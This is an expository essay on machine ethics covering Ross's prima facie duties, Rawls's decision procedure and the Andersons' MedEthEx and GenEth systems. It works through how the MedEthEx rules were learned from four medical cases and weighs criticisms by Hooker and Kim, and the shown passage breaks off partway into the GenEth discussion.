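# Machine learning of rules for weighing ethical duties, and the case for limiting autonomous machines to matters on which ethicists agree

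## Conflicting duties and the missing rule for weighing them

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy that aims to make machines behave acceptably towards people. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began to publish work on how to get from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases to a general rule that a machine can apply when duties conflict. They used machine learning to find the rule. Their first system, a medical adviser, learned from four cases. They later argued that machines should not act on their own where ethicists disagree about what is right. Other researchers have tried numerical weights, neural networks and large language models.

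In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. A cash machine that pays out the right sum is an implicit ethical agent. Its designers designed it not to cheat anyone, but nothing in its program represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and works out from them what to do. The Andersons want explicit agents because they can justify a choice by giving the principle behind it. To build one, they needed a theory of right action, and they started from one published in 1930.

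### Ross's seven duties

You have promised to meet a friend for coffee. On the way you come across an accident with several people hurt. You know first aid, and the paramedics have not arrived. If you stop, you break the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) uses this case to illustrate the theory of Ross, an Oxford moral philosopher. Almost everyone would say that you should stop, but people disagree about why.

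In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) rejected two simple answers. Kant held that the duty to keep a promise never gives way to the duty to relieve distress, so on his view you should walk on to the café. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall recognised a single duty, to produce as much good as possible, and settled every apparent conflict by asking which action produces more. Ross called this view "ideal utilitarianism", which counts virtue and knowledge as goods alongside pleasure. It gives the right verdict at the roadside but, Ross thought, for the wrong reason. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would let you produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing, and that all else is equal. On the utilitarian view, you must break the promise. Ross thought that on reflection we do not believe this, and that only a much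 larger difference would justify breaking it.

Utilitarians answer that all else is never equal, because every broken promise weakens the trust that makes promising useful. Ross included effects on trust in the calculation. If keeping the promise strengthens trust by x and breaking it weakens trust by y, breaking it still produces slightly more good overall when the good done to B exceeds 1,000 by slightly more than x + y. The utilitarian is then committed to breaking it.

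This does not refute utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes cases that go back to Ross's critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge. In one, Anne promises a poor man $100 in six months, but he wins the lottery before then. Hardly anyone thinks she still has to pay. A utilitarian can readily explain why, while Ross had to argue that she had really promised to pay a *poor* man.

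Ross's own account of the roadside is that two duties meet there, one of keeping promises and one of relieving distress, and that in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty". Each is what he called a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the situation at hand. He listed seven:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation
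- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for services one has received
- justice, in the sense of happiness in proportion to merit
- beneficence: improving the condition of others
- self-improvement in virtue and intelligence
- non-maleficence: not injuring others

He did not claim that the list was complete or final. Later in the same chapter he grouped justice and self-improvement under a general duty to produce good, so some scholars count five duties.

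Ross apologised for the term "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may prove false. He meant a real feature of the situation, which still counts when another duty outweighs it. He compared this to gravity, where each force on a body tends to move it in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces. So the promise you break at the roadside still counts. You feel some compunction, and you owe it to your friend to make up for the missed meeting.

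### Why Ross gave no ranking

For Ross, the right act is the available act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he gave no way to calculate that balance. He did think that duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude weigh heavily, and that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to do good (we may not kill one person to keep another alive). Beyond this he saw "no general rules" for comparing duties, and he relied on Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception."

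Ross's reason was that an act's rightness depends on its whole nature. Keeping a promise is not enough to make an act right, because the same act may also injure someone, whereas an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it. He compared judging an act to judging a poem, which nobody does by deduction from a list of its beauties and defects. He thought that the general duties are self-evident, but that the judgement that a particular act is right is only ever probable opinion, which is "highly fallible" but the only guide we have.

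Ross anticipated the objection that this leaves us without a principle for deciding between conflicting duties. He first replied that ideal utilitarians have the same problem, because when they must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure, they too have only an opinion about which is the greater good. He added that there is no reason to expect all right acts to be right for the same reason. In 1971 the political philosopher John Rawls wrote that a theory with several principles and no reasoned way of weighing them is "but half a conception". Ross's defenders can answer that Rawls's own system has an implausible consequence. Rawls ranked basic rights strictly above a fair distribution of benefits, and it is hard to believe that no gain to the worst off, however large, could justify a trivial breach of a right.

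### Rawls's procedure and reflective equilibrium

Twenty years before that remark, Rawls (1951) had described in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* how one might arrive at principles for settling conflicts of interest. He first defined the competent judges whose verdicts should count. A competent judge is at least normally intelligent, knows the ordinary facts of the world and the facts of the case, keeps an open mind, allows for his own biases and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls deliberately left the judge's moral principles out of this definition, because if he had included them, the judges' agreement with a principle would have been no evidence for it.

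A competent judge's verdict qualifies only if the judge stands neither to gain nor to suffer by it, has looked carefully into the facts, feels certain, and did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle. The conflict must be an actual one, preferably of a familiar and not especially difficult kind. Other competent judges must also decide similar cases the same way, since Rawls found it unreasonable to trust a judgement "if competent persons disagree about it".

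The next task is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. People should also come to accept the principles through open discussion, and the principles should resolve cases that had perplexed people. When a principle conflicts with a verdict, we should sometimes, on reflection, keep the principle and give up the verdict.

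In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls developed this into the method he named reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow from a wide version. Narrow equilibrium matches principles to one person's verdicts on cases, after smoothing out some irregularities. It may only describe how that person thinks, as a grammar describes how someone speaks, and two people can reach different narrow equilibria. Wide equilibrium also tests principles and verdicts against rival moral theories and what we know about people and societies. Some utilitarians reject even the wide version. Richard Brandt objected that if our initial moral judgements have no credibility, making them cohere cannot give them any, because fictions can also be coherent.

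### Four principles for medicine

In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which gave medicine a shorter list of duties than Ross's: respect for the patient's autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Like Ross's list, it has no rule for weighing duties that conflict. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) recounts their example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library when a patient needs her to stay late. She should ask how urgent the trip is, whether it can wait and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient is likely to die without her, the patient's life weighs more. Beauchamp and Childress call this balancing, and it closely resembles Ross's procedure at the roadside. They also recommend "specification", which means narrowing a principle until it guides action. For example, respect for autonomy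 can be specified to include following the advance directives of patients who have since become incompetent. But two principles can still conflict after both have been specified.

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that no moral theory ties the four principles together, so the principles give no unified guide to action. Raanan Gillon, a defender of the approach, counts the lack of a fixed order as "a major advantage". Putting autonomy first, for example, would impose an Anglo-American preference on cultures that care more about family and community. Braus agrees with the critics enough to propose a tie-breaker, a duty to reduce unnecessary suffering.

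### The demand for a decision procedure

The Andersons treated the problem as one of incomplete theory. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) sets four requirements for an acceptable theory of right action. The theory must be consistent, never making one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It must be complete, with an answer to every dilemma. It must also be practical enough to follow, and its answers must agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

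They had first programmed Jeremy Bentham's theory, which does well on three of these. It holds that the right action is the one with the greatest net pleasure for everyone it affects. The program, which they named Jeremy, takes ratings from 2 to −2 of the pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, multiplies each rating by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and adds up the results for each action. The arithmetic always yields an answer, though sometimes a tie. But it can favour killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

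Ross's duties look far more plausible, but Anderson and colleagues argue that his theory can fail all four requirements without a decision procedure (a method for finding the right action when duties conflict). The charge of inconsistency is the weakest. Ross saw no contradiction in an act being both prima facie right and prima facie wrong, because what you must do depends only on the verdict on the whole act. The charge of incompleteness is harder to answer. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) describes a man who has promised to clear his elderly parents' gutters today when a friend whose car has broken down asks for a lift and reminds him that he owes her a favour. A machine has no intuitions to consult about such a case. People may have different intuitions or none, and they tend to favour whichever duty suits them.

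The Andersons' remedy borrows from Rawls. They collect dilemmas on which ethicists agree, have a program abstract a principle from the verdicts, test the principle on further cases and refine it where it goes wrong. Rawls had warned that there are no mechanical methods for discovering principles, but the Andersons use an algorithm for that step. They also include invented cases, whereas Rawls admitted only actual conflicts. In their 2006 procedure, they resolve every clash between principle and verdict by changing the principle, which leaves out Rawls's fourth test, in which a good principle can reveal a bad verdict. The method is therefore close to narrow equilibrium. It can state clearly what ethicists think, but it doesn't establish whether they are right.

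Ross would have denied that a theory of duties needs a rule for weighing them, and moral particularists go further. Ross believed that breaking a promise always counts against an act, however slightly. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, denies that a consideration must count the same way in every case. For example, the pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. If Dancy is right, it is a mistake to build a machine that scores actions against a fixed list of duties, however it weighs them.

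Defenders of decision procedures can fairly reply that two cases alike in every relevant respect must receive the same verdict, so some pattern connects features to verdicts. The question is whether anyone can state that pattern briefly and find it from a limited number of cases. This may be possible in a narrow area where the same few duties keep recurring, and Rawls himself expected success only in "delimited areas". Ross's objection still serves as a warning that the next case may have a feature that none of the earlier ones had.

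This is also a good reason to begin with an adviser. An adviser only recommends, and the person it advises may know something the program does not. Anderson and colleagues give more practical reasons: an adviser can serve one group of people in a limited set of circumstances, ask its user for the facts, and leave a dilemma to the user when ethicists disagree about it. A machine that acts on its own must establish the facts itself, and no person reviews its decision before it takes effect.

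### How a program can learn a rule from cases

Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming (ILP) for the learning step. An ILP program receives true and false examples of a relation and searches for if-then rules (Horn clauses) that cover every true example and no false one. Here, the relation is "this action is ethically preferable to that one".

A toy version needs only two duties, beneficence and fidelity, each scored from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). Stopping at the accident scores +2 on beneficence and −1 on fidelity, while going on to the café scores −2 and +1. The duty differential is one action's score on a duty minus the other action's score on the same duty, so stopping is 4 ahead on beneficence and 2 behind on fidelity. In a second case, you have promised to be a witness at a friend's wedding, and a neighbour would like help with a sofa. Going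 to the wedding scores −1 on beneficence and +2 on fidelity, while helping the neighbour scores +1 and −2. If the experts say that you should stop at the accident and go to the wedding, each judgment gives a true statement that one action is preferable to the other. Swapping the actions in each statement gives a false one, which makes four examples in total.

| Statement | Beneficence differential | Fidelity differential | Example |
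|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is preferable to coffee | +4 | −2 | positive |
| The wedding is preferable to the sofa | −2 | +4 | positive |
| Coffee is preferable to stopping | −4 | +2 | negative |
| The sofa is preferable to the wedding | +2 | −4 | negative |

The program might start from the most general rule possible, that any action is preferable to any other. This covers the negative examples as well, so the program adds a condition: the beneficence differential must be at least 3. Now the rule covers the accident and neither negative example, but it misses the wedding. A further clause fills the hole: *or* the fidelity differential must be at least 3. The two clauses together fit all four examples, and learning stops. (Simply adding the two differentials would sort these examples equally well. Anderson and colleagues chose ILP because they doubted that fixed weights could express the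 way real duties interact.)

This rule is "complete" and "consistent" in ILP's sense, which concerns only the four examples. The Andersons' requirements of the same names concern every dilemma, and the toy rule fails both. Suppose that in a new case breaking a promise is 3 ahead on beneficence and 3 behind on fidelity. Breaking the promise is then preferable under the beneficence clause, but keeping it is preferable under the fidelity clause. If the differentials are only +1 and −1, neither clause applies and the rule gives no answer. A program can search for such contradictions because the clauses are explicit, but it can't resolve one without a further verdict from the experts. If they favour breaking the promise in the new case, the program has to raise the threshold in the fidelity clause from 3 to 4. The two clauses would still conflict wherever breaking the promise is at least 3 ahead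 on beneficence and at least 4 behind on fidelity, and the experts would have to rule on those cases too.

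## MedEthEx: a rule learned from four medical cases

Before they tried logic, the Andersons built Jeremy, a program that adds up pleasure and displeasure. It dates from a 2004 workshop, according to the project list on their website, Machine Ethics. Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version might follow Bentham's theory better than people do, since it would do the sums exactly, favour nobody and consider every available action. They moved on because the theory clashes with ethicists' intuitions.

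A second program, W.D., was named after Ross's initials and used his duties. Each duty had a numerical weight, so fidelity or justice could count against an action that produced more pleasure. But Anderson and colleagues came to think that linear weights, with one fixed multiplier per duty, cannot express how duties relate. They did not know whether the relation is transitive, meaning that if fidelity outweighs gratitude and gratitude outweighs self-improvement, fidelity must outweigh self-improvement.

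MedEthEx keeps one feature of Jeremy, the Andersons' previous system. It uses the factors in Bentham's arithmetic, which are how strong an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects, but combines them into a single score for each duty.

That system was MedEthEx, an adviser for health care workers. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, hoped it would be a first step towards machines that can deal with patients in an ethically sensitive way. Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, gives a philosophical reason for starting with an adviser, which is that people can build one without having to judge the machine's own ethical status.

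### A competent patient refuses treatment

A health care worker has recommended a treatment, and her competent adult patient has refused it. She may not force it on him, so she must decide whether to accept his decision as final or try again to change his mind. She owes him respect for his autonomy, but he may have refused out of fear or because he misunderstood something.

Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because they saw more agreement in biomedical ethics than in other areas of applied ethics. Health care workers also tend to have the facts the program needs. The dilemma involves three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, namely non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Anderson and colleagues hoped to add the fourth, justice, later if bioethicists turned out to agree about it.

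A patient's refusal is fully autonomous only if he understands his condition and what is likely to happen without treatment. He must also be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from other people or lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears or values that will probably change over time.

Each action receives a score for each duty:

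| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | probably prevents severe harm to the patient | probably improves his quality of life significantly | following his wishes, in the belief that his decision is fully autonomous |
| +1 | probably prevents some harm | probably improves it somewhat | following his wishes, in the belief that his decision is not fully autonomous |
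| 0 | neither causes nor prevents harm | neither action would improve it | not used |
| −1 | probably leads to some preventable harm | the other action would have improved it somewhat | trying again to change his mind |
| −2 | probably leads to severe preventable harm | the other action would have improved it significantly | not used |

The two actions get opposite scores on harm and benefit. If trying again scores +2 for preventing severe harm, accepting the refusal scores −2 for allowing it. Three facts therefore define a case: how much harm is at stake (none, some or severe), how much benefit is at stake (none, some or significant), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

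### Four cases and four clauses

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18.

A patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and an antibiotic would almost certainly cure it. He refuses it because long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication. The worker should accept his refusal because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

Another patient has a virus that must run its course. He turns down a drug that could only ease some of the symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but too little is at stake to justify pressing him.

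A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, despite clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. In this case, the doctor should try again to persuade him to accept treatment.

The last patient has a very large benign growth on his face. It has damaged his career and social life, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. He refuses simple, safe surgery. The doctor is convinced that depression is causing him to refuse and that the operation could transform his life. Here too, she should try to persuade him.

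In the table, each triple gives the scores for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Virus | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
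| Surgery | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Swapping the actions in each case gave four negative examples, with the signs of all the differentials reversed. From all eight examples, MedEthEx learned four clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for every differential, and one action is preferable to another if at least one clause holds.

| Clause learned from | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
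|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | at least 3 |
| Virus | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| Chemotherapy | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| Surgery | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

The minimums are just high enough to exclude the negative examples. In the virus clause, the limit of −1 on non-maleficence excludes the reversed chemotherapy case (−2, −2, +2), and the limit of −3 on beneficence excludes the reversed surgery case (0, −4, +2). The program treats values between the positive and negative examples as safe until a new case shows otherwise. Anderson and colleagues call this "somewhat speculative" and compare it to reflective equilibrium, in which a principle is kept until a case requires changing it.

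Suppose a woman with severe pneumonia refuses hospital admission because she wrongly believes the ward has run out of oxygen. Severe harm and some loss of quality of life are at stake, and her refusal rests on a mistake. Trying again scores +2, +1 and −1, and accepting scores −2, −1 and +1, so the differentials in favour of trying again are +4, +2 and −2. The autonomy differential of −2 is below the 3 required by the antibiotic clause and the −1 required by the virus clause, so both fail. The chemotherapy clause holds, since 4 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2, so trying again is preferable. No clause holds in the opposite direction (−4, −2, +2), so there is no contradiction. If she understood her situation perfectly and still refused, accepting would score +2 on autonomy. The autonomy differential in favour of accepting would then be 3, so accepting would be preferable under the antibiotic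 clause.

Anderson and colleagues also put the four clauses into words. The worker should try again only when the refusal falls short of full autonomy and accepting it would either allow some harm, however slight, or cost the patient a significant benefit. When a refusal is fully autonomous, accepting it is right in all nine cases. For the other nine, the clauses give these answers:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
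|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at stake | accept | accept (virus) | try again (surgery) |
| Some harm | try again | try again (chemotherapy) | try again |
| Severe harm | try again | try again | try again |

### Whether fixed weights could do the same

The four training cases make it possible to test the claim that weights are not expressive enough. Let n, b and a be the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. To reproduce the verdicts, the weighted sum of the differentials has to be positive in every case:

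- antibiotic: −4n − 4b + 3a > 0
- virus: −2b + 2a > 0
- chemotherapy: 2n + 2b − 2a > 0
- surgery: 4b − 2a > 0

No set of weights can satisfy all four conditions, even if some weights are negative. The chemotherapy case requires n + b > a, so 4(n + b) > 4a. The antibiotic case requires 4(n + b) < 3a. Together these require 3a > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. But doubling the virus inequality and adding the surgery inequality cancels b and leaves 2a > 0, so a must be positive.

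Anderson and colleagues are right about these numbers. Between the chemotherapy case and the antibiotic case, the harm and benefit at stake double from 2 to 4, while the autonomy differential rises only from 2 to 3. If harm and benefit together outweigh autonomy in the chemotherapy case, they must also outweigh it in the antibiotic case under a weighted sum with the same weights.

But the differential of 3 in the antibiotic case depends on the scale, which scores respect for a fully autonomous refusal at +2, one step above respect for a doubtful one. The cases don't determine the size of that step. If the score is +4 instead, the differential becomes 5, and weights of 3, 3 and 5 give sums of 1, 4, 2 and 2, all positive.

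These weights give the wrong verdict in one of the other 14 cases. When the refusal is not fully autonomous and some harm but no benefit is at stake, the sum in favour of trying again is 6 − 10 = −4, yet the learned principle recommends trying again. To correct this, n must be greater than a. The surgery case already requires b to be more than half of a, so 4(n + b) must exceed 6a, and the differential for a fully autonomous refusal must be above 6. If it is 7, the weights n = 8, b = 4 and a = 7 reproduce all 18 verdicts, so on a short scale a large enough number has the same effect as an absolute priority.

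A more modest but still good argument for ILP remains. An ethicist who scores one refusal +1 and another +2 means that the second deserves more respect, but probably has no view on whether it deserves twice as much or six times as much. A weighted sum depends on that ratio. ILP produces clauses that a doctor can read and that, in this dilemma, depend only on the order of the levels. Weights are still a reasonable option, and METHAD, a later clinical adviser, learns them.

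### How much the program discovered

MedEthEx learned from four cases and then gave the right answer in the other 14. This is limited evidence of generalisation, because most of those answers follow from the training cases by common sense. If it is right to accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, it is right to accept one when less is at stake, and this alone settles eight of the 14. Anderson and colleagues themselves note that if an action is preferable in one case, it is also preferable in any case where it does at least as well on every differential. Applying this inference to all four training cases settles 12 of the 14.

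In the two remaining cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and some or severe harm is at stake, but no benefit. The four examples did not determine the answer in either case. The program preferred clauses with as few conditions as possible, so it put no condition on beneficence in the chemotherapy clause, which therefore gave "try again" in both. A more cautious clause that also required some benefit to be at stake would have fitted the same four examples but given no answer in these two cases.

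The most interesting part of the principle depends on this guess. Anderson and colleagues say the result supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm weighs more than the duty to do good, since any harm justifies another attempt, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is severe. None of the training cases had harm at stake without benefit. The program's guess matched the ethicists' verdicts, which counts in its favour, but as two successes rather than 14.

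Anderson and colleagues took the verdicts from their project's own ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus, and from a few pages of *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. They did not poll a panel. The verdicts on the remaining 14 cases followed the same view as those on the four training cases, so the principle's success on them is evidence that it summarises that view correctly, but not that other bioethicists share the view.

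Even as a summary, the rule holds only for this dilemma. The scores allow 729 combinations of differentials, and outside the 18 cases the clauses can contradict each other. If two actions are equal on beneficence and autonomy, and one is a single point better on non-maleficence, the chemotherapy clause makes the less harmful action preferable, but the virus clause, which tolerates a deficit of one point, makes the more harmful one preferable. None of the 18 cases has this form, because their non-maleficence differentials are always even and autonomy always differs by 2 or 3. But Anderson and colleagues planned to try the rule on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, where the problem could arise.

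The hardest judgements come before the rule is applied, when someone scores the case. In the virus case, a doctor who thinks easing the symptoms would significantly help the patient has to score the benefit at 2. The scores then match those of the surgery case, and the advice changes to "try again". A doctor who regards the religious patient's belief as an irrational value that he may well abandon has to treat his refusal as less than fully autonomous. Because his life is at stake, the advice in his case also changes.

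The scoring of the chemotherapy case is questionable in another way. Anderson and colleagues count the patient's earlier death as a harm and the lost months of life as a lost benefit, though these are the same loss. If they counted this loss only once, as a lost benefit, the case would have some benefit and no harm at stake, as in the virus case. The experts' verdicts on the two cases would then contradict each other, and no rule based on these three duties could fit both.

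MedEthEx has an interface that asks its user questions about the case and turns the answers into scores, following paths that its designers drew up with knowledge from ethicists. This makes scoring more uniform, but it puts much of the ethics into the questions, which the program did not learn. GenEth, the Andersons' later system, moves some of this work into a dialogue with an ethicist.

### Hooker and Kim's objections

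In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), J. N. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University agreed with the Andersons that machines should follow principles, and that some of these must protect people's dignity even when a calculation of benefits would override it. They objected to taking the principles from ethicists' intuitions and to the way the Andersons handle autonomy.

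Hooker and Kim argue that an intuition is not an argument. Experiments suggest that morally irrelevant features of a situation sway people's intuitions, and they doubt that professional ethicists do better. Their evidence for this doubt was at first indirect, a review of whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite further studies and conclude that ethicists' judgements are as vulnerable to bias as anyone else's. Hooker and Kim also find it odd to base a machine's ethics on human intuition when one of the main reasons for building driverless cars is that people make mistakes. And the method gives no answer where ethicists disagree, although a machine may be in a situation where doing nothing is also a choice.

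Kim and colleagues add the logical objection that no conclusion about what we ought to do follows from purely factual premises, such as those about how people behave. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon producing racist and misogynistic messages. They think training on ethicists' opinions does not solve the problem, because one needs independent principles to tell whether the training data are any good. Using the learning system to supply those principles would be circular.

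The comparison with Tay is unfair to MedEthEx, which was trained on moral judgements, such as "the doctor should accept this decision", rather than on records of how doctors treat patients who refuse. A general moral principle can follow from particular moral judgements without deriving an "ought" from an "is". The charge of circularity is more serious. If the project's ethicist was wrong about the surgery case, nothing in the program could have revealed the error, and the learned rule would have reproduced it.

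The Andersons answer that ethics has experts, with "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" (quoted in Hooker and Kim). In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson says that they began with this medical dilemma because "the ethics is clear" there, and that machines should do better than copy human behaviour. Restricting the method to clear cases does weaken the objection, since a bias that changes the verdict in a close case may make no difference in an obvious one. But this defence depends on the cases being clear, and a poll of bioethicists would have been a simple way to check.

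To discuss autonomy, Hooker and Kim imagine a company whose manager is unjustly accused of fraud. The company can send her to prison by testifying falsely against her, which would satisfy the media and raise its share price, benefiting 10,000 people. If each person's benefit counts as one point of beneficence, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to rule out the false testimony. If only one shareholder benefited, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

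This is a strong objection to adding up weighted scores, as W.D. did. It does not apply to MedEthEx, which computes no total that more shareholders could increase. Its scale stops at 2 however many people benefit. If respecting the manager's autonomy scores +2 and violating it scores −2, the differential is 4. The antibiotic clause then makes refusing to testify falsely the preferable action, whatever the scores for harm and benefit.

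This answer is hard to reconcile with Susan Leigh Anderson's claim in the interview that every duty is prima facie and none is absolute. In MedEthEx a fully autonomous refusal always wins, even when the patient will die without treatment, so respect for autonomy behaves like an absolute duty. That is defensible when only the patient bears the consequences, but much less so if he has a contagious disease and refuses the antibiotic that would stop him from infecting his family. MedEthEx does not score harm to anyone but the patient. The Andersons can reply that they never meant the principle for such cases, and that other kinds of dilemma need their own duties, examples and principle. That reply is consistent, but it means the program has not learned how much autonomy weighs against other people's welfare.

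### Rules derived from the form of reasons

Hooker and Kim propose deriving rules without expert verdicts, from requirements that any coherent reasons for action must meet. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so an action has the form of a conditional, "if certain reasons apply, do this", which they call an action plan. A programmer can write such conditionals into a machine. In their account the machine is not a moral agent, and the requirements apply to the rules that its programmer gives it.

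Their generalisation principle comes from Kant. Suppose you steal a watch from a shop because you want one and can get away with it. If these reasons justify the theft for you, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply. But if everyone in that position stole, the shop would lock up its watches, and you could no longer get away with it. Your reasons undermine themselves, so the theft is wrong. Hooker and Kim write the condition in the notation of modal logic, where C(a) stands for agent a's reasons and A(a) for the action:

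◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

P means "it is physically possible that", and the diamond means that the agent can rationally believe what follows it. The formula therefore requires that the agent a can rationally believe it is physically possible to have these reasons and act on them while everyone else with the same reasons does the same.

The result of the test depends on how the reasons are described. An ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss could pass, since few drivers are in that position and the siren would keep working if they all did the same. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of his reasoning. If he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he is in a hurry. He then fails the test, because the city would crack down if every ambulance driver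 in a hurry used the siren.

A joint autonomy principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's coherent plans. If you intend to cross the road to catch a bus once no cars are coming, I violate your autonomy by dragging you back when the road is clear, but not by dragging you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, because your plan never included crossing in front of a car. Interference is also compatible with autonomy when you have given informed consent to it, or when your own plan is unethical. Finally, a utilitarian principle requires the agent to choose the action with the greatest expected utility among those that pass the other two tests. These principles protect the manager because prison interferes with her plans, so the autonomy principle rules out the false testimony before the agent considers the shareholders' interests.

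Hooker and Kim test their approach on a medication example from the Andersons' work. A patient declines a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, and a reminder system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons say it should not, because the loss is small and notifying would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for an argument for this in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only a statement of opinion. In Hooker and Kim's own terms, notifying violates nothing, because the patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but a preference is not a plan of action. They assume that notifying produces more utility, so their principles favour it, contrary to the Andersons' verdict.

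They then change the case so that the patient loses some privileges after a notification. A rule of notifying whenever a patient misses a dose would now interfere with the plans of patients who never agreed to it. Limiting the rule to patients who have given informed consent would avoid this, because they keep their privileges if they take their medicine, and cannot coherently plan to miss a dose and keep their privileges anyway. The consent has to be real, so the staff must explain the consequences and the patient must have realistic alternatives.

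Kim and colleagues later developed this into a division of labour between ethical theory and observation. Theory yields a "test proposition" for each rule, and observation, possibly by machine learning, establishes whether the proposition is true. To test the watch thief's plan, one might ask shop owners how they would react if theft became common. Facts about what people value can help establish whether a test proposition is true, but they are never the source of the ethical principle.

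This approach improves on MedEthEx by separating respect for autonomy from the number of people who benefit, and by giving a reason for each rule beyond expert agreement. But it too needs human judgement. Hooker and Kim acknowledge that people must still identify the most general true description of an agent's reasons, and that the programmer must apply the principles. They regard these as matters of fact. They also do not analyse the notion of interference, and Kim and colleagues say they do not try to defend their chosen principles.

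A driving example from Kim and colleagues suggests how much can depend on such details. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking hard may cause a rear-end collision, but the driver can rationally believe that it might not, "even if this is improbable", so braking passes the autonomy test. Not braking fails the test, because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian would escape serious injury. Most people would agree that the driver should brake. But the test's result does not depend on how likely the collision is or how many people are in the second car, as long as there is some chance that they will be unhurt.

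The medication example has a similar weakness. Hooker and Kim define autonomy as freedom from interference with one's plans, which excludes a patient's wish to keep her refusal private. Someone who thinks this wish deserves respect will doubt the definition because it excludes the wish, and that doubt relies on a judgment about a case.

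## GenEth: rules built in dialogue with ethicists

MedEthEx started with three duties from medical ethics and a scale for each. No ready-made list of duties exists for a car that can take control from its driver. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that builds the list as it runs.

GenEth starts with no duties. It assumes only that actions have ethically relevant features, such as harm or benefit, that each feature can be present or absent to some degree, and that there is a duty either to minimise or to maximise each feature. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, choosing the better of two actions in each case and entering the relevant features and their degrees. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise a feature that is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise a feature that shows the opposite pattern.

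### How a contradiction adds a duty or a finer scale

One example is the medication reminder that Hooker and Kim criticised. In an early demonstration, the Andersons worked through four cases to determine whether the system should notify an overseer when a patient doesn't take her medicine.

In one case, the patient refuses a drug and will come to harm unless she takes it on time. The system should notify. The ethicist enters harm as the relevant feature, and GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, scored −1 or +1.

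In the next case, the drug would make the patient only slightly more comfortable, and the system should not notify. The relevant feature is benefit, which is absent from the better action, so GenEth proposes a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the duty becomes one to maximise benefit. The better action then does worse on the only duty entered for the case, so if the verdict is right, another feature must favour staying silent. GenEth prompts for one, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

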